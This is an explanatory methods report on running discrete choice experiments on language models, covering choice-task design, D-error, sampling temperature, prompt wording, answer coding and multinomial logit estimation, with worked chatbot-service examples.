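# Using discrete choice experiments to measure what language models prefer in responses

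## What a choice experiment measures when the respondent is a language model

A discrete choice experiment is a survey method for measuring how much each feature of a product or service affects people's decisions. Respondents repeatedly choose between two or more options, each described by a set of features. A statistical model then estimates the weight of each feature from these choices. Researchers in marketing, health care, transport and environmental policy have long used the method on people. More recently, they have given the same surveys to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly to learn what a model favours in a response, such as accuracy, a kind tone or a low price.

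*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the method's basic terms. An *attribute* is a feature on which options can differ, such as price, and its *levels* are the values it can take. A *profile* is one option, with one level of every attribute. A *choice task* is one question in which the respondent picks one of two or more profiles. For example, *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers from 320 hospital inpatients in Sichuan about paid consultations with a pharmacist. The six attributes included the pharmacist's rank, the length of a session (5, 10 or 15 minutes) and the fee (10 or 15 yuan). Each patient completed nine choice tasks, plus a tenth that repeated the first to check consistency, and could pick option A, option B or neither.

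### Why bundles and not ratings

If the researchers had asked those patients to rate each feature alone, fewer medication errors and more effective treatment would both have scored near the top of the scale, and nobody would know which one a patient would give up to get the other. Xiao and colleagues instead made the two outcomes alternative levels of a single attribute, so patients had to choose between a consultation aimed at errors and one aimed at efficacy. Patients tended to choose the one aimed at errors. Similarly, asking about price alone would show only that patients like low fees, but a patient who chooses a 15-yuan session with a specialist over a 10-yuan session with a generalist gives some indication of how much more they would pay for expertise.

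Conjoint analysis, the family of methods that includes choice experiments, draws on the economist Kelvin Lancaster's idea that people value a product for the combination of attributes it provides. Early conjoint studies asked respondents to score each complete bundle of attributes, as Xuan, Hwang and Lee recount in *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026). Shoppers rarely score products. They compare the options and pick one, and *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) makes the same argument for choice tasks. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) adds a technical reason, which is that choices, unlike scores, fit directly into a theory of choice with a ready-made statistical model. For language models, Xuan and colleagues used pairs because earlier work had found that models agree with human judgement more often when they compare two things than when they score one.

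A choice experiment measures only trade-offs among the attributes the researcher lists, across the levels listed for each. The Sichuan patients seemed fairly indifferent to the fee, but the fee varied only between 10 and 15 yuan, and Xiao and colleagues rightly limit the finding to that range.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

To turn picks into weights, researchers need an assumption about how picks come about. The usual one is the *random utility model*. Each option has a value to the respondent, its utility *U*, which splits into a systematic part *V* and a random part *ε*:

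$$U = V + \varepsilon, \qquad V = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Each *x* is the level of one attribute, and each *β* is that attribute's *coefficient*, the change in utility when the attribute increases by one unit or changes from its reference level. The respondent picks the option with the highest *U*. For people, *ε* represents influences the researcher cannot observe, such as passing moods, misread questions and features not included as attributes.

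Since the researcher never observes *ε*, the model can only yield a probability. The respondent picks A over B when *V*<sub>A</sub> + *ε*<sub>A</sub> exceeds *V*<sub>B</sub> + *ε*<sub>B</sub>, which is to say when *ε*<sub>B</sub> − *ε*<sub>A</sub> is smaller than *V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the random parts. The economist Daniel McFadden, in work from the early 1970s, took them to be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve, and the probability comes out in a compact form, the *logit*:

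$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

An invented example makes this concrete. A company sells a chatbot response service with four attributes: accuracy (high or low), empathy (present or absent), speed (fast or slow) and a monthly price between $0 and $50. Suppose the coefficients for some respondent are 2.0 for high accuracy, 1.0 for empathy, 0.5 for speed and −0.02 for every dollar of price. One choice task then looks like this:

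| Attribute | Coefficient | Service A | Adds to *V* | Service B | Adds to *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.0 | high | 2.0 | low | 0 |
| Empathy | 1.0 | absent | 0 | present | 1.0 |
| Speed | 0.5 | slow | 0 | fast | 0.5 |
| Monthly price | −0.02 per dollar | $30 | −0.6 | $10 | −0.2 |
| **Total *V*** | | | **1.4** | | **1.3** |

Accuracy gives A a lead of 2.0. Empathy and speed offset 1.5 of that, and B's $20 lower price offsets another 0.4. The remaining gap is 0.1, so the respondent picks A with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>), or 0.525. If A cost $35, the two services would tie exactly. If B were also accurate, its *V* would rise to 3.3 and the probability of picking A would fall to about 0.13.

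The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. Adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 0.525, so a forced choice between two services cannot show whether the respondent likes either of them. An option to decline helps. *Social Priors* (2026) had language models choose between pairs of tasks, with the option to opt out. It set the utility of opting out at zero, which gave the other utilities a fixed point of comparison.

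The example calculates probabilities from given coefficients. In a real study, the researcher starts with the picks and looks for the coefficients that make them most likely. These can be one set for all respondents or, in a mixed logit, a distribution across respondents.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and normally draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. If the model is told to answer a choice task with a single letter and does so, its whole answer is one such draw.

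*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) gives an example. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, flight B costs $350 and takes two, and the model must answer A or B. Meta's Muse Glimmer assigned a probability of 0.438 to the cheaper flight, and Google's Gemma 4 12B assigned it 0.915. Both models have public weights (the numbers that training produced), so Mohammadi could read the probabilities directly from the model instead of tallying repeated answers. He then rescaled the probabilities of the two letters to sum to one. This step matters more for some models than others. In a similar test, one version of Llama 3.1, Meta's older open model, assigned about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the two letters. In the logit formula, the gap between the flights (A minus B) is about −0.25 for Muse Glimmer and 2.4 for Gemma. A single answer from each model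 would not have shown the size of the gap.

*Temperature* is the setting that governs the draw. The software divides every logit by it before computing the probabilities:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)/\tau}}$$

Here *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the logits of the two letters and *τ* is the temperature. If *u*<sub>A</sub> exceeds *u*<sub>B</sub> by 0.1, as with the two chatbot services, the model answers A with probability 0.525 at temperature 1, with probability 0.73 at temperature 0.1, and every time at temperature zero. A gap of 10 would also give A every time at temperature zero, so a survey run at that temperature records which letter had the higher logit in each task, but not how much higher it was.

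Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the two formulas match exactly. Drawing a token in the usual way is the same as adding an independent Gumbel term, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. The assumption McFadden had to make about people therefore holds for token sampling by construction. With an open-weight model, researchers can also read the systematic part directly, which they can't do in a human study.

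The proof concerns the letters "A" and "B", so it would also hold for a model that ignored the options and always leaned towards the first letter. Experiments are needed to show whether the logit gap between the letters is a sum of attribute effects, as the *V* of a choice experiment requires. Buchanan and Foster tested this by giving 12 models pairs of investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. Every model put the higher probability on a portfolio with more return and less risk than its rival. In the seven open-weight models, a simple utility function of return and risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logit gap, once the researchers had averaged out the effect of which portfolio came first. That is a good fit, but return and risk are numbers, and the result may not carry over to attributes such as "empathetic".

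Buchanan and Foster also tested the logit model's assumption that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged, with worse results. They added a portfolio worse than both of the originals and scored each model on an index where 1 means that the odds did not change. Scores ranged from 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1 to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. They interpret this to mean that the order in which a model ranks options is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not. Coefficients estimated from two-option tasks may well mispredict choices among three options.

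There is also some doubt about what the random term *ε* represents when the respondent is a model. At temperature 1, part of it is the randomness in sampling the answer. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, fitted a logit to 240 hotel-room choices made at temperature zero, where almost none of that randomness remains. They argue that the random term then reflects unobserved differences between choice tasks. That is defensible, but it changes the meaning of *ε* to include everything in the prompt that affects the answer but is missing from the sum of attributes. When a study samples its answers, temperature also affects the size of the estimated coefficients, which matters most in studies that repeat the same task many times.

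Researchers cannot always set the temperature. Reusens and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT-5 family because it does not support temperature zero. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had neither temperature controls nor logits for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, temperature has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI warns in its developer reference, *Create chat completion*, that support for settings can differ for newer reasoning models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the answer letter is no longer the first token, and its probability depends on the steps written in that run. Mohammadi switched reasoning off or to its minimum, and Buchanan and Foster used only models that answer at once. The cleanest measurements therefore describe models answering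 with little or no reasoning, unlike a commercial chatbot that reasons first. To measure such a chatbot's preferences, the researcher usually has to ask many times and count the letters.

### Three questions that one survey can ask

A researcher could show a model the table of chatbot services and ask which service the model itself prefers, tell it to choose for a user, or ask which service people would pick. The profiles, the two letters and the fitted logit model could be the same in all three cases, but the coefficients would mean different things.

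Some studies measure *what the model itself picks*. In *How AI Chatbots Choose Medical Solutions*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Yi, He and colleagues (2026) ran a choice experiment on six chatbots with seven attributes of medical communication and called the result "AI response preference". In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they picked, which gives the choice at least some consequence.

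Hotel and shopping studies mostly measure *what the model picks on a user's behalf*. Reusens and colleagues prompt the model to act as an assistant to someone who relies on it for all decisions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) fits a logit model to the product choices of AI shopping agents. Sun and colleagues give the model a shopper's statement of need and have it pick between a standard and a premium version of the product. Across the ten models whose logits they could read, doubling the relative price of the premium version cut its share of choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised that share by 44 points. These results suggest that models respond to attributes in the expected direction, at least when they shop for someone else.

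Market researchers and political scientists who hope to replace or supplement human respondents want to know *what the model predicts people would pick*. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) prompts the model to simulate a particular survey respondent. Xuan and colleagues built "customer digital twins" from the posting histories of Reddit users and report that the twins predicted the real users' preferences with 87.73% accuracy. They could calculate that figure only because they had real users to compare the twins with. Researchers studying a model's own preferences can check them only against the model's other choices and its behaviour.

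These distinctions matter because models don't give the same answers to all three questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models stories in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, a colleague, a friend or a relative, and varied the final question: is it right to report it, do people report it, or do you report it? When the question was what is right, the median rate of "yes" was above 0.9 in every model. When it was what people do, the rate was much lower and depended heavily on how close the witness was to the culprit. The models' answers about themselves were close to their answers about what is right. These were yes-or-no questions about crime, which are quite different from a choice between chatbot services. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) is statistically closer to a choice experiment, because it estimates how features of an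 argument affect a model's judgement of whether the argument would change someone's mind. Most of the coefficients moved towards the human values when the prompt asked the model to predict another person's reaction instead of answering as that person.

On its own, the question "which do you prefer?" doesn't specify what role the model should answer in, so a large coefficient on accuracy could reflect the model's prediction of what users want. *Social Priors* addresses this by varying who the task is for. In different versions of the same task, a user needs the result, a third party will use it, the model does the task for its own interest, nobody will read the result, or the model may choose freely.

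From here on, this report is about what the model itself picks, and it uses studies of delegated choice and of prediction as evidence about the method. A model that leans towards option A when it books a hotel room may well do the same when it picks a chatbot service, because the letters and the logit are the same. The coefficients do not carry over, because how much a model will pay for a refundable booking on a traveller's behalf doesn't show how it weighs empathy against accuracy.

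## Building the choice tasks

To find out what a model itself picks, a researcher has to decide which attributes to describe, which levels to give each attribute, and how to combine those levels into pairs of options.

### Choosing attributes and levels

In surveys of people, researchers usually gather candidate attributes from earlier studies, ask experts to narrow them down and test the wording on a small group. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025) followed these steps in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, which surveyed 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China. They searched studies from 2015 to 2022, then held three rounds of consultation, starting with ten experts from fields such as law, ethics and AI. Based on the experts' comments, they dropped attributes that were too general and refined the levels of the rest. They then tested the descriptions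 on 100 women and reworded those that were still unclear. The final six attributes were the chatbot's accuracy, how easy its answers are to understand, the monthly fee, whether it collects background information, how practical its information is and what topics it covers.

Health experts choosing attributes for a patient study have some idea of what patients worry about, but nobody has comparable experience of what sways a model. One shortcut is to borrow the attributes of a human study. Reusens and colleagues took theirs from a survey of hotel guests in Hong Kong, whose designers had chosen them with the hotel's managers. Borrowing attributes lets researchers compare models with people. However, the list contains only features that someone expected to matter to guests, so a feature that sways models but not people would be left out.

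Attribute lists from human studies also reflect the habits of researchers. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of what patients, clinicians and the public want from medical AI. Of their 163 attributes, 37% concerned usability, and the most common of these was the format in which the AI presents information. Yet format was the least important attribute in 9 of 30 settings, while effectiveness was the most important in 17. A researcher who copied the most common attributes would include several that people barely care about.

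Pilots are easier to run with a model than with people. The researcher can change one attribute at a time and see whether the model's answer changes. With an open-weight model, the researcher can also check whether the gap between the logits of the two answer letters changes. In pilots with people, researchers often ask respondents to think aloud, which shows how they understand the descriptions. A model can produce a commentary too, but it may not describe how the model chose its letter.

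Levels need as much care as attributes. Almost any respondent who understands the words will prefer "high accuracy" to "low accuracy", so the researcher knows the sign of the coefficient in advance and learns only its size relative to the other coefficients. The medical survey by Yi and colleagues has many attributes of this kind, such as diagnostic accuracy and empathetic support, and the six chatbots leaned towards the better levels, as expected. To learn the *direction* of a preference, a researcher needs levels on which reasonable respondents could differ. For example, a response could be 50 or 300 words long, open with sympathy or with the answer, or recommend one treatment or list several.

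The size of a coefficient also depends on the levels. One model may treat "low accuracy" as 50% and another as 90%. Wang, Min and colleagues avoided this problem by using five numeric levels, from 60% to 100%. The researcher still has to choose the range, however. Zhang and colleagues point to a study that varied accuracy from 60% to 100% but diagnosis time only from 0 to 30 minutes. They suggest that the narrow range may have made time look less important than it was.

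### Combining levels into profiles and pairs

A *full factorial design* contains every possible profile. If the price in the example of the chatbot services moves in steps of $10 from $0 to $50, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 profiles and 1,128 possible pairs. Wang, Min and colleagues had 3,200 possible profiles, which would make more than five million pairs. They used a *fractional factorial design* instead, a small subset of profiles that still allows separate estimates for each attribute. Here is such a subset for accuracy, empathy and speed, with four of the eight possible combinations:

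| Service | Accuracy | Empathy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | present | fast |
| 2 | high | absent | slow |
| 3 | low | present | slow |
| 4 | low | absent | fast |

Each level appears twice, a property called *level balance*. The design is also *orthogonal*, which means that each level of one attribute appears equally often with each level of every other attribute. If every accurate service were also empathetic, the survey could not show which of the two features the respondent liked.

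In the smaller design shown in the table, a service is fast exactly when accuracy and empathy are both good or both bad. Suppose a model's preference for empathy is stronger when the service is accurate. This *interaction* would look like a preference for speed in the analysis. The four profiles can identify *main effects*, the effects of single attributes, only if there are no such interactions.

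An orthogonal set of profiles can also produce poor pairs. A pair is *dominated* when one profile is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Service 1 is at least as good as every other service on each attribute and better on two, so three of the six possible pairs are dominated. The other three pairs each trade one attribute for another and have the same level on the third. Having the same level is called *overlap*, and we learn nothing from a task about an attribute on which its two profiles overlap.

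Wang, Min and colleagues cut their 3,200 profiles to 25, used one as the reference and paired it with each of the other 24. That kept the survey short, but no woman compared two of those 24 directly. A very good or very bad reference profile would also make many tasks one-sided.

Political scientists often use a simpler method and draw the level of every attribute at random. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* explains that independent random levels let a researcher estimate an attribute's average effect on the chance of being picked without assuming that utility is a simple sum. But random pairing creates many dominated pairs. In the 48-profile chatbot example, 519 of the 1,128 pairs (46%) are dominated. The share falls as attributes are added. Reusens and colleagues used seven attributes and paired 480 hotel rooms at random into 240 tasks. About 19% of all possible pairs of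 those rooms are dominated if a higher floor counts as better.

### Comparing designs by their D-error

Researchers often compare designs by *D-error*, a single number that measures how imprecise the estimated coefficients will be. Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of the 25 experiments with a known design method used designs meant to have a low D-error or the equivalent.

The calculation starts with how much each task can reveal. For a task with two options, let *d* be the list of differences between the profiles (A minus B) and *p* the probability of picking A. Adding up the tasks gives the *information matrix*:

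$$I = \sum_{\text{tasks}} p(1-p)\, d\, d^{\top}$$

The weight *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when the respondent is equally likely to pick either option. It falls towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. The inverse of the information matrix is Ω, the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients in large samples. Its diagonal contains the variance of each estimate, and the other entries show how far the errors in different estimates move together. With *K* coefficients, as *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) defines it for a single respondent,

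$$\text{D-error} = (\det \Omega)^{1/K}, \qquad \Omega = I^{-1}$$

A lower D-error means more precise estimates.

Suppose a survey has four tasks and only two attributes, accuracy and empathy, each coded 1 for the better level and 0 for the worse. Two tasks trade one attribute against the other, and two have a dominated option. The two tasks of each kind can differ in which service comes first, since reversing the order doesn't change the information. The last three columns use the coefficients from the earlier example, 2 for accuracy and 1 for empathy.

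| Tasks | One service | The other service | *d* | Lead in *V* | *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | accurate, no empathy | inaccurate, empathetic | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.1966 |
| 3 and 4 | accurate, empathetic | inaccurate, no empathy | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.0452 |

Before there are any data, a researcher might assume that both coefficients are zero. Every *p* is then 0.5 and every weight is 0.25:

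$$I = 2(0.25)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}+2(0.25)\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse is the same matrix, its determinant is 1, and so the D-error is 1. With coefficients of 2 and 1, the result is quite different:

$$I = 2(0.1966)\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}+2(0.0452)\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.484&-0.303\\-0.303&0.484\end{pmatrix}$$

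The determinant of this matrix is about 0.142, so the determinant of Ω is about 7.04, and the D-error is the square root of that, 2.65. Since the covariance matrix is inversely proportional to the number of respondents, the researcher would need about 2.65 times as many as calculated under the zero assumption. Most of the loss comes from the dominated tasks, where the respondent picks the better service 95% of the time, so each additional answer adds very little information. The design is still orthogonal, but the errors in the two estimates now have a correlation of 0.63.

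Removing the dominated tasks would make the design worse. From tasks that only trade accuracy against empathy, we could estimate the difference between the two coefficients but not their sizes, since 2 and 1 would fit the answers exactly as well as 12 and 11. A better fix is to replace tasks 3 and 4 with two tasks in which both services are equally accurate and only one has empathy. These tasks are still dominated, but the lead is 1 instead of 3, and the D-error falls to 2.54, so a little overlap can help. In the full example, a price difference can also reduce the lead. If the accurate and empathetic service costs $50 a month more than its rival, its lead falls from 3 to 2 and the task's weight rises from 0.045 to 0.105.

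The best design depends on the coefficients, which the survey is supposed to find. *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020) recommends building a pilot design with all coefficients set to zero, estimating rough values from the pilot and using them to build the final design. *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing* (2024) describes another approach, which averages a design's performance over a range of plausible coefficients. Suppose the coefficients seem equally likely to be (0, 0) or (2, 1). The original four tasks have D-errors of 1 and 2.65, an average of 1.83. The version with overlap has D-errors of 2 and 2.54, an average of 2.27. The original design is then the safer choice, although it is slightly worse if the coefficients are (2, 1).

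D-errors are comparable only between designs that use the same units and coding. Recoding the levels from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 would lower the D-error of the original design under zero coefficients from 1 to 0.25, without changing the tasks or the answers.

### Opt-outs and labels

Human surveys about chatbots often let respondents reject both options. Wang, Min and colleagues offered "choose neither", and *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China*, a survey of 1,034 members of the public and 826 health professionals, also included an opt-out. The opt-out adds a third term to the denominator of the logit formula. If its utility is set at zero, the respondent in the earlier example, who values the services at 1.4 and 1.3, declines both about 11% of the time. This would rise to 55% if both services were inaccurate, slow and without empathy, at $50 and $40 a month.

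For a model, "neither" is harder to interpret. A chatbot may pick it because both services are poor, or because its training discourages it from stating preferences. Buchanan and Foster also found that a third option can shift the odds between the first two. A forced choice is therefore the cleaner way to measure trade-offs. To find out whether the model would accept the winner, the researcher can ask separately in a new conversation.

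The names of the options matter too. Options can have meaningful names, such as "car" or "bus" (a *labelled* design), or generic ones, such as "Option 1" or "A" (an *unlabelled* design). *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) tested both on people choosing how to travel. Putting the name in the heading rather than in a row with the other attributes did not significantly change the coefficients, but it slightly raised willingness to pay. The paper also cites an earlier study of cancer screening in which labels drew attention away from the attributes.

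Company names would be risky labels in a survey of models, because a model could recognise a name and ignore the attributes listed below it. A researcher who wants to study the effect of the name can make it an attribute. As Jin and colleagues point out, both services in a task can then have the same name, so the respondent has to choose based on the other attributes. Even the letters A and B are not neutral for a model, so each pair should appear in both orders.

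### Tasks that check the respondent

Dominated tasks are poor for estimating coefficients but useful for checking whether a respondent reads the profiles. Researchers surveying people may also repeat a task to see whether the answer stays the same, or look for respondents who always pick the same option. Ride, Goranitis and colleagues (2024), in *A reporting checklist for discrete choice experiments in health*, do not require such tests or take a position on removing people who fail them, but they ask researchers to report any removals. In one of their examples, 4% of participants chose the same screening option in all eight tasks, and the study's researchers kept them because those answers could have been logical preferences.

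Both checks work differently for a model. In the chatbot example, the most lopsided task sets an accurate, empathetic, fast and free service against an inaccurate, cold, slow one at $50. The better service has a utility 4.5 higher, so even at temperature 1 the respondent should pick it 99% of the time. A model that picks it only when it comes first is probably responding to position. Detecting this requires showing the task in both orders.

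Repeating a task can mislead in either direction. At temperature zero, a model given the same text in two separate conversations will nearly always give the same answer, so it passes the check even if it ignored the attributes. At temperature 1, two answers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For the two services at 1.4 and 1.3, *p* is 0.525, so the answers agree only about half the time, although nothing about the model has changed. For a dominated task with *p* at 0.95, they agree 91% of the time. It is more useful to repeat the task with a change that should not matter, such as a different order of options or attributes.

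Removing failing respondents can also distort the results. Reusens and colleagues dropped four smaller models, partly because some always chose the first option or seemed to prefer higher prices. They disclosed this, and the coefficients of a model that ignores the options would mean little. But the remaining results describe only the models that passed, because a study that keeps only models with sensible coefficients can't show that models in general have them.

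### One conversation or many

People who get tired may settle for the first acceptable option, which survey researchers call *satisficing*. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) therefore used six attributes and eight tasks, within the range where earlier research had found no satisficing. Wang, Min and colleagues split their 24 tasks into four blocks of six and added a repeated task to each, so no woman had to answer more than seven.

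A model doesn't tire, so a researcher can give it the whole design. Presenting all 1,128 pairs of chatbot services in both orders would take 2,256 short prompts. Minimizing D-error is therefore less important as a way to save effort. The choice of pairs still matters, because a task in which one option is clearly better reveals little about the preferences of a model or a person. How much independent evidence repeated answers provide is a separate question.

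The researcher has to decide whether the tasks share a conversation. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, can ask the questions one after another in a single conversation, put them all in one prompt, or start a new conversation for each. The model answers each question without seeing the others only when each has its own conversation. When the questions follow one another in a single conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the input for the next one.

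This can undermine the statistical analysis. The logit model treats the random terms in different tasks as independent, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* also assumes no carryover between tasks. Suppose a model is almost indifferent between an accurate service and a cheap one, and picks the accurate one in the first task by chance. If it then keeps picking accuracy to stay consistent with its first answer, that one chance choice determines many later ones. The coefficient on accuracy would look large and precise, but a second run might show the opposite.

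Good evidence shows that shared context affects answers, though little of it comes from choice experiments. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), three models scored a business venture on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or all at once. Many scores differed significantly between the two arrangements, and the paper recommends separate prompts when independence matters. In *CAPE* (2025), models answered personality questionnaires with their earlier answers still in context. Changing the order of the questions had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo but shifted the personality profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. These four models are now old, but *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that the problem persists, since it finds that the influence of earlier answers differs across models, releases and system prompts (the standing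 instructions that come before a user's message).

Some researchers want earlier answers to influence later ones. *SCBO* (2026) groups related survey questions into one prompt so that a model simulating a particular person can use the links between that person's answers. For measuring a model's own preferences, though, a new conversation for every task is the better default. A shared conversation is worth running as a separate test to see how much the coefficients change.

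### The prompt and the coding of answers

*Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) divides the procedure into three parts: an instruction that sets the situation, a description of the options, and a step that extracts the choice. A minimal prompt for the chatbot example could read:

> Two chatbot services are described below. Choose according to your own preference, not on behalf of a user.
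>
> Option A: high accuracy, no empathy, slow, $30 a month.
>
> Option B: low accuracy, empathy, fast, $10 a month.
>
> Answer only with A or B.

The second sentence specifies whose preference counts, and the last line limits the answer to one letter. *Large Language Models for Market Research* also tested prompts that have the model reason before it chooses. The letter then comes at the end of a longer text, so extracting it takes more care. A program that looks for the first capital A would count "A faster service would suit me, so B" as a choice of A.

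Each answer becomes one row of data that records the choice, with 1 for A and 0 for B, and the differences between the two profiles. Attributes whose levels are words have to be coded as numbers. *Dummy coding* gives the reference level 0 and the other level 1, so the coefficient is the whole difference between them. *Effects coding* uses −1 and 1 for an attribute with two levels, which halves the coefficient, so an accuracy effect of 2.0 becomes 1.0. Both describe the same choices, but a reader who doesn't know which coding a study used could misread its coefficients by a factor of two.

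Sometimes the model will not choose either letter. It may say that both services have merits, or that as an AI it has no preferences. In a survey with an opt-out, such an answer should not count as "neither", because the model has declined the question without rejecting the services. Treating the answer as missing is more accurate, but if the model refuses mostly when one of the services is inaccurate, the remaining answers come from an unusual set of tasks, and an analysis that leaves out interactions can give a distorted coefficient. The researcher should store the full text of every answer and count refusals by attribute level. If the researcher asks again until the model gives a letter, those answers should be marked in the data, because the model may answer a second request differently from the first.

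### What published studies report

The DIRECT checklist sets out what a report of a choice experiment in health research should contain. Its developers began with a literature review and then refined the list in studies with 45 experts, according to the University of Melbourne's *Publication of the DIRECT checklist*. The 26 items cover the whole process, including how the researchers derived the attributes and built the design, what they randomised and whether they removed any respondents.

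Zhang and colleagues applied the checklist to their 27 studies of medical AI, all of which surveyed people. On average the studies reported 84% of the items, with a range from 50% to 100%. Every study described its purpose and its attributes. The gaps were mostly in the design of the tasks and the survey:

| Item | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Which effects the design can identify | 10 of 27 (37%) |
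| What the researchers randomised | 14 of 27 (52%) |
| How well the statistical model performed | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Whether they used the pilot to update the design | 17 of 27 (63%) |

Zhang and colleagues stress that these figures measure reporting, not the quality of the studies, so a study that doesn't mention randomisation may still have randomised. But if a study doesn't report the first item, readers can't tell whether a coefficient on speed might actually reflect an interaction between accuracy and empathy, as in the design with four profiles.

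In a survey of models, the response rate is the share of prompts that produced a usable answer letter, and the respondents' characteristics are the exact model version, date, temperature and system prompt. A report should also state whether the model completed the tasks in one conversation or separate ones. Randomising the order of the options deserves more attention than it gets in human studies, because a model that always answers A will appear to value accuracy if the more accurate option usually comes first.

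## Estimating preferences with multinomial and mixed logit

### Laying out and coding the data

Most programs for choice models expect one row of data for every option in every task. *Discrete choice models*, a textbook chapter that teaches the method with the R package mlogit, uses this layout. Here are two tasks from one run of the chatbot survey:

| Run | Task | Option | Accuracy | Empathy | Speed | Price | Picked |
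|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

For tasks with two options, the single row of differences described earlier holds the same information as the longer layout. The longer layout can also include a third option or an opt-out.

Accuracy, empathy and speed have two levels, so each needs only one column. An attribute with three levels needs two. Suppose the survey also varied the chatbot's tone, and a language model's utilities for a neutral, warm and effusive tone were 0, 0.9 and 0.3. Dummy and effects coding would represent the tones like this:

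| Tone | Dummy columns (warm, effusive) | Effects columns (warm, effusive) | Effect under dummy coding | Effect under effects coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Warm | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Effusive | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Each coefficient compares a tone with the neutral tone under dummy coding, and with the average of the three tones, which is 0.4, under effects coding. The program prints no coefficient for the neutral tone, but its effects-coded value must be −0.4 because the three effects sum to zero. A reader who sees the effects-coded value of −0.1 for "effusive" could conclude that the language model dislikes effusive answers, when it prefers them to neutral ones. The significance tests also differ, since dummy coding tests the difference from neutral and effects coding tests the difference from the average.

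Separate columns for each level also allow an effect to change direction. In *Public preferences for policies promoting a healthy diet*, Dieteren, Bonfrer and colleagues (2022) had 599 Dutch adults choose between policy packages, and coded each level against the absence of the policy. A 20% tax on sugary drinks made a package more attractive than no tax, while a 50% tax made it less attractive. A single coefficient for the size of the tax would have hidden this because it forces the effect to be linear. Response length could show a similar pattern if a language model prefers 150 words to either 50 or 300.

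### The multinomial logit likelihood

In a *multinomial logit*, all respondents share one set of coefficients. For any candidate set of coefficients, the logit formula gives the probability of each answer in the data. With the coefficients from the earlier example (2.0 for accuracy, 1.0 for empathy, 0.5 for speed and −0.02 per dollar), the respondent picks A in task 1 with probability 0.525 and B in task 2 with probability 0.711. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.373 for both answers. If all the coefficients were zero, that probability would be 0.25, so the example coefficients fit these two answers better.

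This product, seen as a function of the coefficients, is the *likelihood*. Multiplying hundreds of probabilities produces tiny numbers, so programs add up their logarithms instead:

$$LL(\beta)=\sum_t\sum_j y_{tj}\,\ln P_{tj}(\beta), \qquad P_{tj}(\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta' x_{tj}}}{\sum_k e^{\beta' x_{tk}}}$$

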